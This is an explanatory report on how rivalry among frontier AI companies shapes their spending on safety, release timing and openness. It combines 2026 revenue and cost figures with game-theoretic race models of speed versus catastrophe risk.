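# How competition between AI companies shapes their decisions on safety and openness

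## The companies, the market and the three decisions

General-purpose AI models are computer programs trained on very large amounts of text, code and images. They can write, program, analyse documents and carry out long tasks for a user. A few companies build the most capable ones, called frontier models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. Each company decides, within the law, how carefully to test a model, who may use it and how much of the technology behind it to share. Competition affects all three decisions, but economists, company executives and their critics disagree about whether it makes companies more or less careful and open.

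Most frontier models are closed. Customers can use Claude or ChatGPT only as a service, and the developer keeps secret the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model behaves. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include the Llama models that Meta released for free in 2023 and 2024.

### How a provider earns and spends money

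Consumers pay a monthly subscription for a chatbot. Businesses buy subscriptions for their staff and also pay, usually per unit of text, for an API, the interface through which their software sends requests to a closed model. An insurer that puts an assistant built on Claude on its website is one of Anthropic's API customers, while the policyholders who use the assistant are customers of the insurer and may not know that Anthropic exists. Providers also sell access to their models through cloud companies, which rent out computing power. OpenAI now also earns about $3 billion a year from advertising in ChatGPT.

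Anthropic relies more on business customers than OpenAI does. Business products brought in around 80% of Anthropic's revenue in mid-2026, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that business customers passed half of OpenAI's revenue only in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic also depends on fairly few accounts. The investor research site Sacra counts more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. Together they supplied 74% of revenue, and some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The five largest customers alone accounted for about a quarter of sales in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic can therefore lose a lot of revenue if a safety rule annoys a few big buyers or a safety failure frightens them.

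On the cost side, training a model is a fixed expense: the company pays it once, however many customers turn up. Serving the model costs something for every request. In symbols,

profit = (*p* − *c*) × *q* − *F*

where *p* is the price of a unit of output, *c* the cost of serving it, *q* the number of units sold and *F* the cost of research and training. (Safety testing before release belongs mostly in *F*. Watching for misuse afterwards belongs mostly in *c*.) If two models are nearly interchangeable, customers take the cheaper one, and the sellers undercut each other until *p* is barely above *c*. Economists call this Bertrand competition. It is pleasant for customers, but it leaves nothing to pay for *F*.

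A company escapes that trap if it has a moat, meaning an advantage that rivals find hard to copy, such as computing power. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's share prospectus, put the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, or 57% of revenue. In the third quarter Anthropic slipped from an operating profit to a loss of $567 million. The company mostly blamed computing power it had rented at short notice, at significantly higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). So a developer with years of capacity under contract can answer the same request more cheaply than one that has to rent at short notice.

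By early November Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with about half falling due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $70 billion is due within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic can afford this for now, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, and it can leave some of the contracts if partners fail to meet certain conditions. But most of the payments will be due even if a new model is late, which is one reason a delay for testing matters.

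### The market in late 2026

The standard economic account of this market is two years old, and much of it is now history. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, looked back to September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of everything else. By November 2024, sixteen developers had passed the original GPT-4. The top four (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI and Anthropic) sat close together on a leaderboard where users judge two models' answers to the same request. That leaderboard converts a gap of Δ points into a chance of winning:

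P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

The first and fourth companies were 54 points apart, which gave the leader only a 57.7% chance of producing the better answer. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of serving the models, and Korinek and Vipra judged the market to be close to Bertrand competition. OpenAI still led comfortably in users and sales.

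OpenAI no longer leads in sales. Anthropic overtook it in quarterly revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*) and widened the gap in the third. In November, Anthropic listed its shares and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of that month, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). A Korean summary of the Journal's reporting, 박's *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (2026), adds that this was about 20% below OpenAI's internal forecast and that insiders blamed the weak launch of GPT-6.2.

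| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | $10bn | Nolan; Dina |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 47% | almost 50% | Dina |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% | Dina |
| Annualised revenue | about $81bn (end of October) | about $50bn (end of November) | EconoTimes; The Wall Street Journal |
| Computing commitments | about $900bn, half of it by the end of 2030 | about $750bn by the end of the decade | EconoTimes; 박 |

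Annualised or "run-rate" revenue is a projection, typically the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve (Willison, 2026). For a fast-growing company, it is much higher than revenue over the past year. Anthropic's run-rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May. The adjusted margins leave out some costs, such as Anthropic's stock-based pay. The revenue figures also rest on different accounting. When a cloud partner sells access to Claude, Anthropic books the sale as revenue, whereas OpenAI records just the part it keeps from some of its partners' sales. By these figures, Anthropic had about 63% of the $27 billion that the two earned in the third quarter, but like-for-like accounting would probably narrow the gap. Shares of the whole market are harder to estimate because Google and Meta run their AI work inside much larger businesses. For comparison, Korinek and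 Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the entire generative AI market in 2023.

Near-cost pricing also doesn't describe Anthropic well now. Computing and infrastructure took 58% of its third-quarter revenue, so even if all of that spending had gone on serving customers, 42% of revenue would have been left. OpenAI, by contrast, had an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of sales, so it spent more than two dollars for each dollar it took in. The companies still compete on price. Dina, citing Bloomberg, attributes part of OpenAI's third-quarter recovery to aggressive price cuts, and Anthropic told investors that price reductions and discounts had cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second quarter and the third.

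Leads in this market don't last long. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had a rough third quarter because customers disliked several of its models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Two months later, OpenAI had a disappointing launch. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, but warned that the lead could be fleeting because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out.

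Google is both a supplier and a rival to Anthropic, which has promised to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, worried about this sort of dependence. He argued that the big technology companies could pick winners through their control of computing power, data, models and distribution, and he expected the market to become less competitive. That hasn't happened so far, at least in sales, where Anthropic, a start-up founded in 2021, leads OpenAI. But it is hard to imagine a newcomer repeating xAI's 17-month climb on a 2024 budget.

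Open-weight developers put competitive pressure on closed companies. Corrigan noted in May 2025 that Chinese firms such as DeepSeek were rivalling American models on performance while competing harder on price and accessibility. The best open-weight models are still Chinese, and they trail the best closed ones by some months. A closed provider can therefore charge a premium for what only its newest model can do, but that premium is likely to shrink once a free alternative catches up.

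### Three decisions

The first decision is how much to invest in safety, meaning the money, staff, computing power and time that a company spends on reducing harm from a model. Time can easily be the most expensive of these. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's sales of $81 billion a year by a tenth. Delaying its release for one more month of testing would cost the company roughly $675 million in revenue, in addition to the testers' salaries.

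Companies also decide who gets access to a model and on what terms. They can sell it to anyone with a credit card, reserve it for organisations they have vetted, or refuse customers in certain countries or lines of business. For the customers they accept, they set guardrails, which limit what the model will do or who may use it for what. For example, a filter can block requests for working code to break into computers.

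The remaining decision is which model weights, research methods, test results and safety techniques to publish and which to keep proprietary. Meta could afford to give Llama away partly because it makes its money from advertising, while a company that depends on API fees would risk more revenue. Companies can also keep technology secret for reasons unrelated to rivals. Corrigan recalls that AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, developed an answering machine when it faced little competition, but kept it off the market for fear of damaging its own business.

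These choices constrain one another. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer decide who uses the model, and users can remove its safeguards. A company that withholds the weights keeps that control, but outsiders have to rely more on the company's own account of how safe the model is.

The companies say they pursue more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which opened its share sale to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. The law requires such a company to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI. How much difference this makes under competitive pressure is an open question. Mowshowitz concluded from the same document that Anthropic would slow frontier development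 only as part of an industry-wide effort, and that it was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

When the insurer's assistant wrongly tells a policyholder that flood damage is covered, the policyholder complains, and the insurer pays or loses business. The insurer then complains to its AI provider or finds another one. Errors like this harm the provider's customer, either directly or, before long, through the customer's users, and the customer can respond by changing providers.

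Suppose a criminal uses the same model to break into a hospital's network. The hospital isn't a customer of the provider, so it has no subscription to cancel. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, which is a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction that the buyer and seller don't take into account.

A company that cares only about profit will spend too little on safety if that spending has diminishing returns and does outsiders some good. Let *s* be its spending on safety, *B*(*s*) the extra income it earns because customers value a safer product, and *E*(*s*) the harm to outsiders, in dollars, that the spending prevents. The company spends until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar, *B*′(*s*) = 1. If it also counted the benefit to outsiders, it would continue past that point until *B*′(*s*) + *E*′(*s*) = 1. Courts can narrow the gap by making the company pay for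 part of the damage, and a founder's conscience or the threat of regulation can also narrow it.

Competition can affect the two terms differently. When the insurer can switch to a rival, *B* becomes more sensitive to safety, and the provider has a reason to spend more on safety. This works only if customers can tell a safer model from a riskier one. If they can't, they will compare prices and features, and safety spending is an obvious thing for the provider to cut. The hospital gains no such leverage when another AI company enters the market, and thinner profit margins may leave the provider less money to protect it.

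Competition can lead companies to weaken safeguards as well as neglect them. A filter that stops criminals may also refuse a bank's security team when it wants to test the bank's own defences. For that customer the filter is a defect, and a competitor with a looser one can offer a more useful product. In the algebra, spending on *E* in this case lowers *B*, and more competition strengthens the incentive to loosen the filter.

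Sometimes the same failure harms both customers and strangers. If a coding assistant leaves a security hole in a company's software, attackers can harm the company first and then use its machines to attack others. A customer who chooses a more careful assistant to protect itself therefore also protects those strangers.

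## How a race to be first moves resources from safety to speed

Delaying a model for another month of testing costs a company revenue, and the company may also lose its lead if a rival is about to release something similar. Engineers and chips assigned to safety also can't be used to make the next model more capable. Economists and philosophers have built several mathematical models of this trade-off. In all of them, labs competing to be first can end up moving faster and taking more risk than they would have if they had decided together. The mathematical models differ on what happens when one lab slows down on its own.

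### A worked example

Suppose *n* labs compete for a prize worth 1, such as control of a large future market. Each lab picks a speed *s* between 0 and 1, and a higher speed leaves less time and effort for safety. A lab wins with probability *s*/*S*, where *S* is the sum of all the labs' speeds. But with probability *S*/*n*, the average speed, a disaster destroys the prize and every lab gets nothing. A lab's expected payoff is therefore

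(*s*/*S*) × (1 − *S*/*n*) = *s*/*S* − *s*/*n*

This is a made-up illustration, and the percentages it produces aren't estimates of any real danger.

For each small unit of speed a lab adds, its chance of winning rises by (*S* − *s*)/*S*² and the risk of disaster rises by 1/*n*. The lab speeds up until these two amounts are equal. If all the labs are alike, that happens at *s* = (*n* − 1)/*n*. At this point no lab can do better by changing its own speed while the others keep theirs, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The risk of disaster is then 50% with two labs, 67% with three and 80% with five.

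In this equilibrium, each of the two labs expects a payoff of 0.25. If both moved at a speed of 0.1 instead, each would still win half the time, but the risk would be only 10% and each would expect 0.45. Either lab could then raise its own payoff to 0.60 by speeding up to about 0.35, which would leave the other with 0.17. The result is a race to the bottom, in which rivals cut safety below the level each would choose if the same rule bound them all.

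Suppose one of the two labs decides to be careful anyway and cuts its speed from 0.5 to 0.18. Its rival sees this and responds. The rival's best reply to a speed of *t* is √(2*t*) − *t*, which comes to 0.42, so it slows down only a little. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to 30%. But the careful lab now has only a 30% chance of beating its rival, and its payoff drops from 0.25 to 0.21, while the rival's rises to 0.49. A smaller cut would also have lowered the careful lab's payoff, which is √(*t*/2) − *t*/2 and is highest at *t* = 0.5.

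The problem is worse with three labs. If one cuts its speed from 0.67 to 0.3, the other two do best by speeding up to about 0.73. Each of those two had a one-in-three chance of winning before the slowdown. Afterward, its chance is closer to even, and a little extra speed raises that chance by more than it would have before.

### The original model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model that most later work starts from. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e*, or "enmity", is how much a team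 minds losing to another. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the gain is *se*ε/µ. The cut also makes disaster more likely, but only if this team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so the cost is ε/*n*. Setting gain equal to cost gives

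*s* = µ/(*en*)

or complete safety if µ/(*en*) is above 1. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 1 − 1/*n*, which gives the same 50%, 67% and 80% as the worked example. Halve the enmity and two teams take full precautions. Raising µ also helps, because skill then counts for more in the race and skimping on safety for less.

Surprisingly, the risk rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with µ = 2 and *e* = 1, both choose complete safety if nobody knows anyone's capability. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions and the risk rises to 33%. If all capabilities are public, it rises to 42%. The leading team then sets its safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, so a leader with a rival close behind takes the fewest precautions. This result looks alarming because the top AI companies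 are so close together on public leaderboards.

The original model by Armstrong and colleagues depends on some strong assumptions, though. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) pointed out in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that even the smallest advantage guarantees a win in that model. In their version, the better performer is only more likely to win, and they varied how decisive a given advantage is. Less decisive races were safer under most settings, and public information often made them safer still, because teams that discovered they were far apart competed less. Armstrong and colleagues' result about information held only when the race was highly decisive.

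Real competition between AI companies seems much less decisive than in the original model. OpenAI's early lead in sales was large but didn't last. Still, a company that believes AI will soon speed up its own research might see the next lead as decisive.

Emery and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. They made the overall risk depend on a weighted sum of the winner's and the loser's precautions, and found that putting more weight on the loser generally makes the race more dangerous. Losers tend to be companies that were behind and cut corners to catch up, and each side is tempted to rely on the other's safety spending. This version better fits the case of the hospital hacked by a criminal with an AI model, since the second-best model on the market may be good enough for such an attack.

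### More rivals and more resources

In the worked example, adding labs always adds risk. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a similar conclusion with a model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. If the industry's total resources are fixed, a larger share goes to speed when more firms compete. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

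In the model, the firms' expected payoff from achieving AGI also goes from positive to negative when their number exceeds a critical level, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in an account of the research by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

A firm can have good reason to join a race that it thinks makes catastrophe more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prize is worth 1 and a catastrophe is a loss of 3 for every firm. If the firm stays out, its rivals carry on and the chance of catastrophe is 40%, so it expects to lose 1.2. If it joins, that chance rises to 42%, but the firm has a one-in-four chance of winning the prize if there is no catastrophe. Its expected result is then 0.58 × 0.25 − 0.42 × 3, a loss of about 1.1. Joining is better for the firm but makes everyone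 else worse off. A chief executive in this position could warn the public about AI, ask for regulation and spend billions on a new model without contradicting themselves.

The effect of extra resources also depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical number. In the model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When there are few firms, it can also lower the chance of a catastrophic outcome, because the firms can fund safety work alongside the race. Above the critical number, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A tax on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few firms and improve it in one with many. Determining which case applies to the real industry would require knowing how much a dollar of safety spending reduces the risk, which is very hard to measure.

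Armstrong and colleagues found one case in which adding teams makes the race safer. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, the weak teams are the ones that cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. For example, with µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, their formula gives a 3% risk with two teams and 1.3% with five. When teams know no one's capability, or everyone's, adding teams increases the risk or, if every team already chooses full safety, does not reduce it.

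### The prize and the shared danger

A lab has two reasons to go too fast: it wants the prize for being first, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. The danger to other labs is an externality. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate the effects of these two reasons and estimate the race's timing.

Gan's model covers a "takeoff period". It begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. Since safety knowledge builds up month by month, a lab makes the period safer mainly by taking longer over it. The rate at which catastrophe threatens in any month is

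λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *Ḟ*] × e^(−*K*)

Here *F* is capability, from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, and *Ḟ* is how fast it is rising. *h*(*F*) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use at all. *k*(*F*) is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, so it counts for more when progress is fast. *K* is accumulated safety knowledge (Gan writes it as *S*). A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to *K*, which cuts the danger at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been. Adding up λ over the whole period gives *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

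Going slower also adds some risk, because the world spends more months exposed to each level of capability. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the amount *H* falls if a lab finishes one month later. A lab accepts the delay if *V* is high enough to make up for what the lab loses by waiting.

What it gives up depends on its rivals. Each lab's payoff is

*U* = e^(−*H*) × e^(−*rT*) × (Π*p* + *B*)

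where e^(−*H*) is the probability that everyone survives, *T* is the number of months the lab takes to finish, *r* is a monthly discount rate, *B* is what the lab is worth if it survives, and Π is an extra prize for commercial leadership, which it wins with probability *p*. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a full year's lead multiplies the odds by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third when all three are level. This is a real first-mover advantage, but far from winner-takes-all.

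A common rule is one that binds every lab at once. If it sets the same research share for all *N* labs to maximise their joint payoff, they should accept another month of delay whenever

*V* ≥ *r*

A lab that is racing accepts it only when

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The discount rate is multiplied by *N* because a lab counts only one *N*th of the danger it adds but keeps all the benefit of finishing sooner. The last term is the value of taking the prize from rivals. It disappears under a common rule, since some lab wins the prize at any common speed. With a discount rate of 0.25% a month and π at one half, the threshold is 0.25% under a common rule and about 8.3% in the race. The contest for the prize supplies 7.5 points of that.

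| Gan's baseline scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions. Gan took them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, and assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research. Gan then chose κ so that the model would reproduce that share. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it depends on all these inputs. It also corresponds to a near halt in capability research, with a lab spending only 0.06% of its computing power on better models.

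If full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule reduces the risk to 3.8%. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race, because impatience and the shared danger would push labs beyond the 50% share even without a prize. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk is 5 to 10%. Gan replies that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the risk is close to 75%.

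The share of the problem that the contest explains also depends on which of the two forces is removed first. Removing the contest from the baseline race lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 of the 69 points that a common rule achieves, so the contest seems to explain 91% of the problem. But if each lab first has to count the whole danger that its own research adds, the contest explains only 39%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger gives every private gain from speed three times as much weight. Averaging the two calculations gives 65%, or 44% in the scenario with a 25% risk. The size of the prize and the failure to count harm to others both matter, but the model can't show which matters more in the real industry.

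More safety research doesn't solve the problem by itself. In Gan's model, if a rule makes every lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, racing labs raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk still falls, from 75% to 54%, but the faster race cancels some of the benefit. One weakness of the model is that the labs then leave no computing power for customers, because serving customers earns them nothing in the payoff formula. A company that depends on sales would presumably hesitate to do this.

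Gan agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that more labs mean more risk, but assumes that each new lab brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed supply. With two labs, the racing share is 11% and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four, labs put as much as they can into capability research and the chance is 81%. These figures assume that an extra lab adds no danger if every lab's research share stays the same. If each lab instead adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

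### When rivals can hold back together

In the models so far, each lab picks its speed once, but real companies watch one another and can change course. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The obvious objection is that a rival would press ahead. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-maximising firms could slow down without a government forcing them.

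Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and the risk may increase the further above it the firm goes. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

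Suppose both firms are exactly at the threshold. Racing makes their capabilities grow faster than safety by 1 − *g*. If both give up racing, each loses its own extra growth but also escapes the damage from the other's, so the cost to each is (1 − *g*)(α − β). If only one gives it up, that firm loses (1 − *g*)α. These costs mark the boundaries of three situations, which depend on how high the effective hazard of racing is:

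- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race. Holding back isn't worth it even if both do it.
- If the hazard lies between the two costs, both racing and mutual restraint can last. What a firm should do depends on what it expects from the other.
- If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, restraint can last, but a race in which both firms always go at full speed can't. The leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

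With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, for instance, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, in which one firm starts slightly ahead. If the leader slows to the speed of safety progress, a cooperative rival catches up and then slows down too, and both stay safe from then on. But a rival that is determined to race will keep going. The slowdown then earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, against 0.3448 from racing immediately. The danger is the same in both cases. Only the rival's strategy differs, and it decides whether caution pays. (These are illustrative parameters, with no attempt to fit them to real companies or calendar time.)

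Patience and faster safety progress both make restraint easier. When safety advances faster, a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less growth. Restraint is harder if it starts late, when capabilities are already far beyond the threshold, because safety would then take so long to catch up that the leader prefers to keep racing.

Secrecy also makes a pause harder to keep, because companies develop models internally before releasing them and a firm could break the pause long before outsiders noticed. If its rival finds out only after a delay *L*, the firm gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). When hazard is in the middle range and below a further limit, mutual restraint holds only if this delay is short enough. When hazard is high, restraint can hold at any delay, but a mutual race is also possible. Outside evaluators who report on internal progress could therefore make a pause easier to keep. Armstrong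 and colleagues found roughly the opposite about information. In their model, knowledge about a rival helps a team judge how many corners to cut, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's it lets a firm respond when the other breaks a pause.

In this model, a higher risk of disaster favours restraint, but Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that it doesn't deter anyone. In a simplified version of the argument, *V* is now the prize for launching AGI first, *q* is the probability of a catastrophe and *D* is the loss it would cause each player. A player who launches first expects (1 − *q*)*V* − *qD*. If the rival launches first, the player gets no prize and still faces the same risk of catastrophe, so it expects −*qD*. The difference is (1 − *q*)*V*, which doesn't depend on *D*, so the severity of the catastrophe gives neither player a reason to let the other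 go first.

The subtraction is correct, but it compares only two outcomes, one in which this player launches and one in which the rival does. If there is a third outcome in which nobody launches yet, the player can avoid *qD* by waiting, and the size of *D* matters again. Tan acknowledges that restraint can be stable if the players choose it before the race begins, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon argued in 2025. But he holds that once a race is under way, each side must assume the other will accelerate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pause at any time and respond to each other's pauses. Neither model can establish whether AI companies are past the point of stopping. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for eleven days in the autumn of 2026, so at least short pauses are possible.

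### Whether one lab's restraint pays for itself

In the worked example, the careful lab made the world safer but put itself at a disadvantage. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, a firm that can credibly commit to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too, and the Harris School of Public Policy adds that all the firms can end up better off. The commitment must be credible because a firm that could quietly speed up again would give its rivals no reason to slow down.

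The model of Armstrong and colleagues can show how this can work, although they didn't consider such commitments. Suppose two teams know nobody's capability, and µ and *e* equal 1, so that both normally choose a safety level of 0.5. If one team commits to 0.6, the other's best reply is about 0.56. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to 42%, and the careful team's payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.28. That team wins slightly less often, but its wins are less likely to end in disaster, and its rival is also more careful.

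The worked example gives the opposite answer because it assumes that every lab's speed adds to the danger, whoever wins. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team's carelessness can hurt it only if it wins, so a team whose rival slows down becomes the likely winner and has more reason to be careful. In the worked example, becoming the likely winner doesn't change how much risk a lab's own speed adds, so if one of two labs slows down slightly, the other barely responds. Real AI risks are of both kinds. A loss of control over the most advanced system would come from the leader, while criminals can misuse any sufficiently capable model.

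In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs. When one lab slows down, each of its rivals becomes more likely to win. This gives the rivals more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But if there are several of them, it also makes the contest between those that remain closer, which is a reason to speed up. For a small slowdown, the first effect is stronger only if

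Π/*B* > *N*(*N* − 2)

This is always true with two labs. Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize of three times *B*, which is exactly on the boundary, so a small cut by one lab doesn't change the others' speed.

If one of the three labs cuts its research share drastically, to the 0.06% that would be best for all of them, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that would follow if all three kept to the same limit. In these scenarios, restraint by a single lab makes the world safer but leaves that lab worse off. Putting these figures into Gan's payoff formula gives the careful lab about a 1% chance of the prize and a payoff roughly a fifth lower than from racing, even though it is much more likely to survive. Each rival's payoff doubles.

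On these accounts, slowing down works best for a company that has few serious rivals, can prove it has slowed, and faces a danger large enough to frighten the others too. The current number of rivals is a problem. With four labs close together at the top, as there were in 2024, Gan's condition holds only if the prize is more than eight times what each company would be worth without it. If the prize is smaller, a modest slowdown by one company would lead the other three to speed up slightly.

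## How rivalry changes release dates and testing time

In the race models, a cautious lab moves more slowly throughout, but a company with a finished AI model only has to decide whether to release it now or keep testing. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) analyzes this choice mathematically. It finds that competition can push companies to release too early, but can also make them wait too long because each hopes to learn from the other's launch.

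### One company deciding alone

The simplest version has one company and two periods. The company's technology is unsafe with probability λ. If it's safe, each period on the market earns the company a profit *B* and gives consumers a surplus *C*, the product's value to them beyond its price. If it's unsafe, releasing it causes harm *D*. The company is liable for only *L* of that, and the remaining *D* − *L* is an externality.

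A company that releases in the first period finds out for certain whether the technology is safe. If it isn't, the company withdraws it and the harm stops. Alternatively, the company can spend the first period testing. The tests never raise a false alarm, but they catch an unsafe technology only with probability β. If they find nothing, the company releases in the second period. When both periods count equally, the expected payoffs are

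release now: 2(1 − λ)*B* − λ*L*

test first: (1 − λ)*B* − λ(1 − β)*L*

Releasing now earns an extra period of profit if the technology is safe. Testing first avoids part of the liability if it isn't.

Take a harm of 100, a liability of 20, a profit of 10 and a consumer surplus of 40. With a 40% chance that the technology is unsafe and tests that catch 80% of unsafe technologies, releasing now is worth 4 to the company and testing first is worth 4.4. For society, which counts the whole benefit of 50 and the whole harm of 100, the figures are 20 and 22. So the company makes the right choice even though it pays for only a fifth of the harm, because it also collects only a fifth of the benefit. In general, private and social timing agree when

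(*D* − *L*)/*L* = *C*/*B*

and here 80/20 = 40/10. If liability were only 10, releasing now would be worth 8 to the company and testing 5.2, so it would launch too early. Full liability of 100 would have the opposite effect. At a 20% risk, for instance, the company would test first when society would do better with an immediate release.

The right liability for a catastrophe might be more than any company could pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) calls a firm that couldn't pay "judgment-proof". Damage beyond the value of the firm's assets costs it nothing more, so it has too little reason to prevent a catastrophe.

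### Adding a rival

Choi and colleagues then add a second, identical company. When both are on the market, they split the profit and liability equally. But if only one releases in the first period and its product is safe, it keeps more than half of the market, a share *k*, after the other enters. This first-mover advantage could come from user data that improves the product, AI tools that speed up the leader's research, or customers' difficulty in switching.

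Keep the profit at 10, the liability at 20 and the risk at 40%. To make the arithmetic easy, let the tests catch every flaw, and let the two technologies be so similar that both are safe or both are unsafe. If both companies test first, each expects 3. If both release at once, each expects 2. The other payoffs depend on how much of the market the first mover keeps:

| First mover's later share | Payoff from releasing alone | Payoff from waiting while the rival releases | Result |
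|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.6 | 2.4 | Both test first |
| 75% | 2.5 | 1.5 | Both test or both release |
| 90% | 3.4 | 0.6 | Both release |

With a share of 90%, each company does better by releasing no matter what the other does, so both release and each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back. This race to the bottom also lowers the total value to society from 30 to 20, even though liability is set at the level that would lead a single company to choose correctly.

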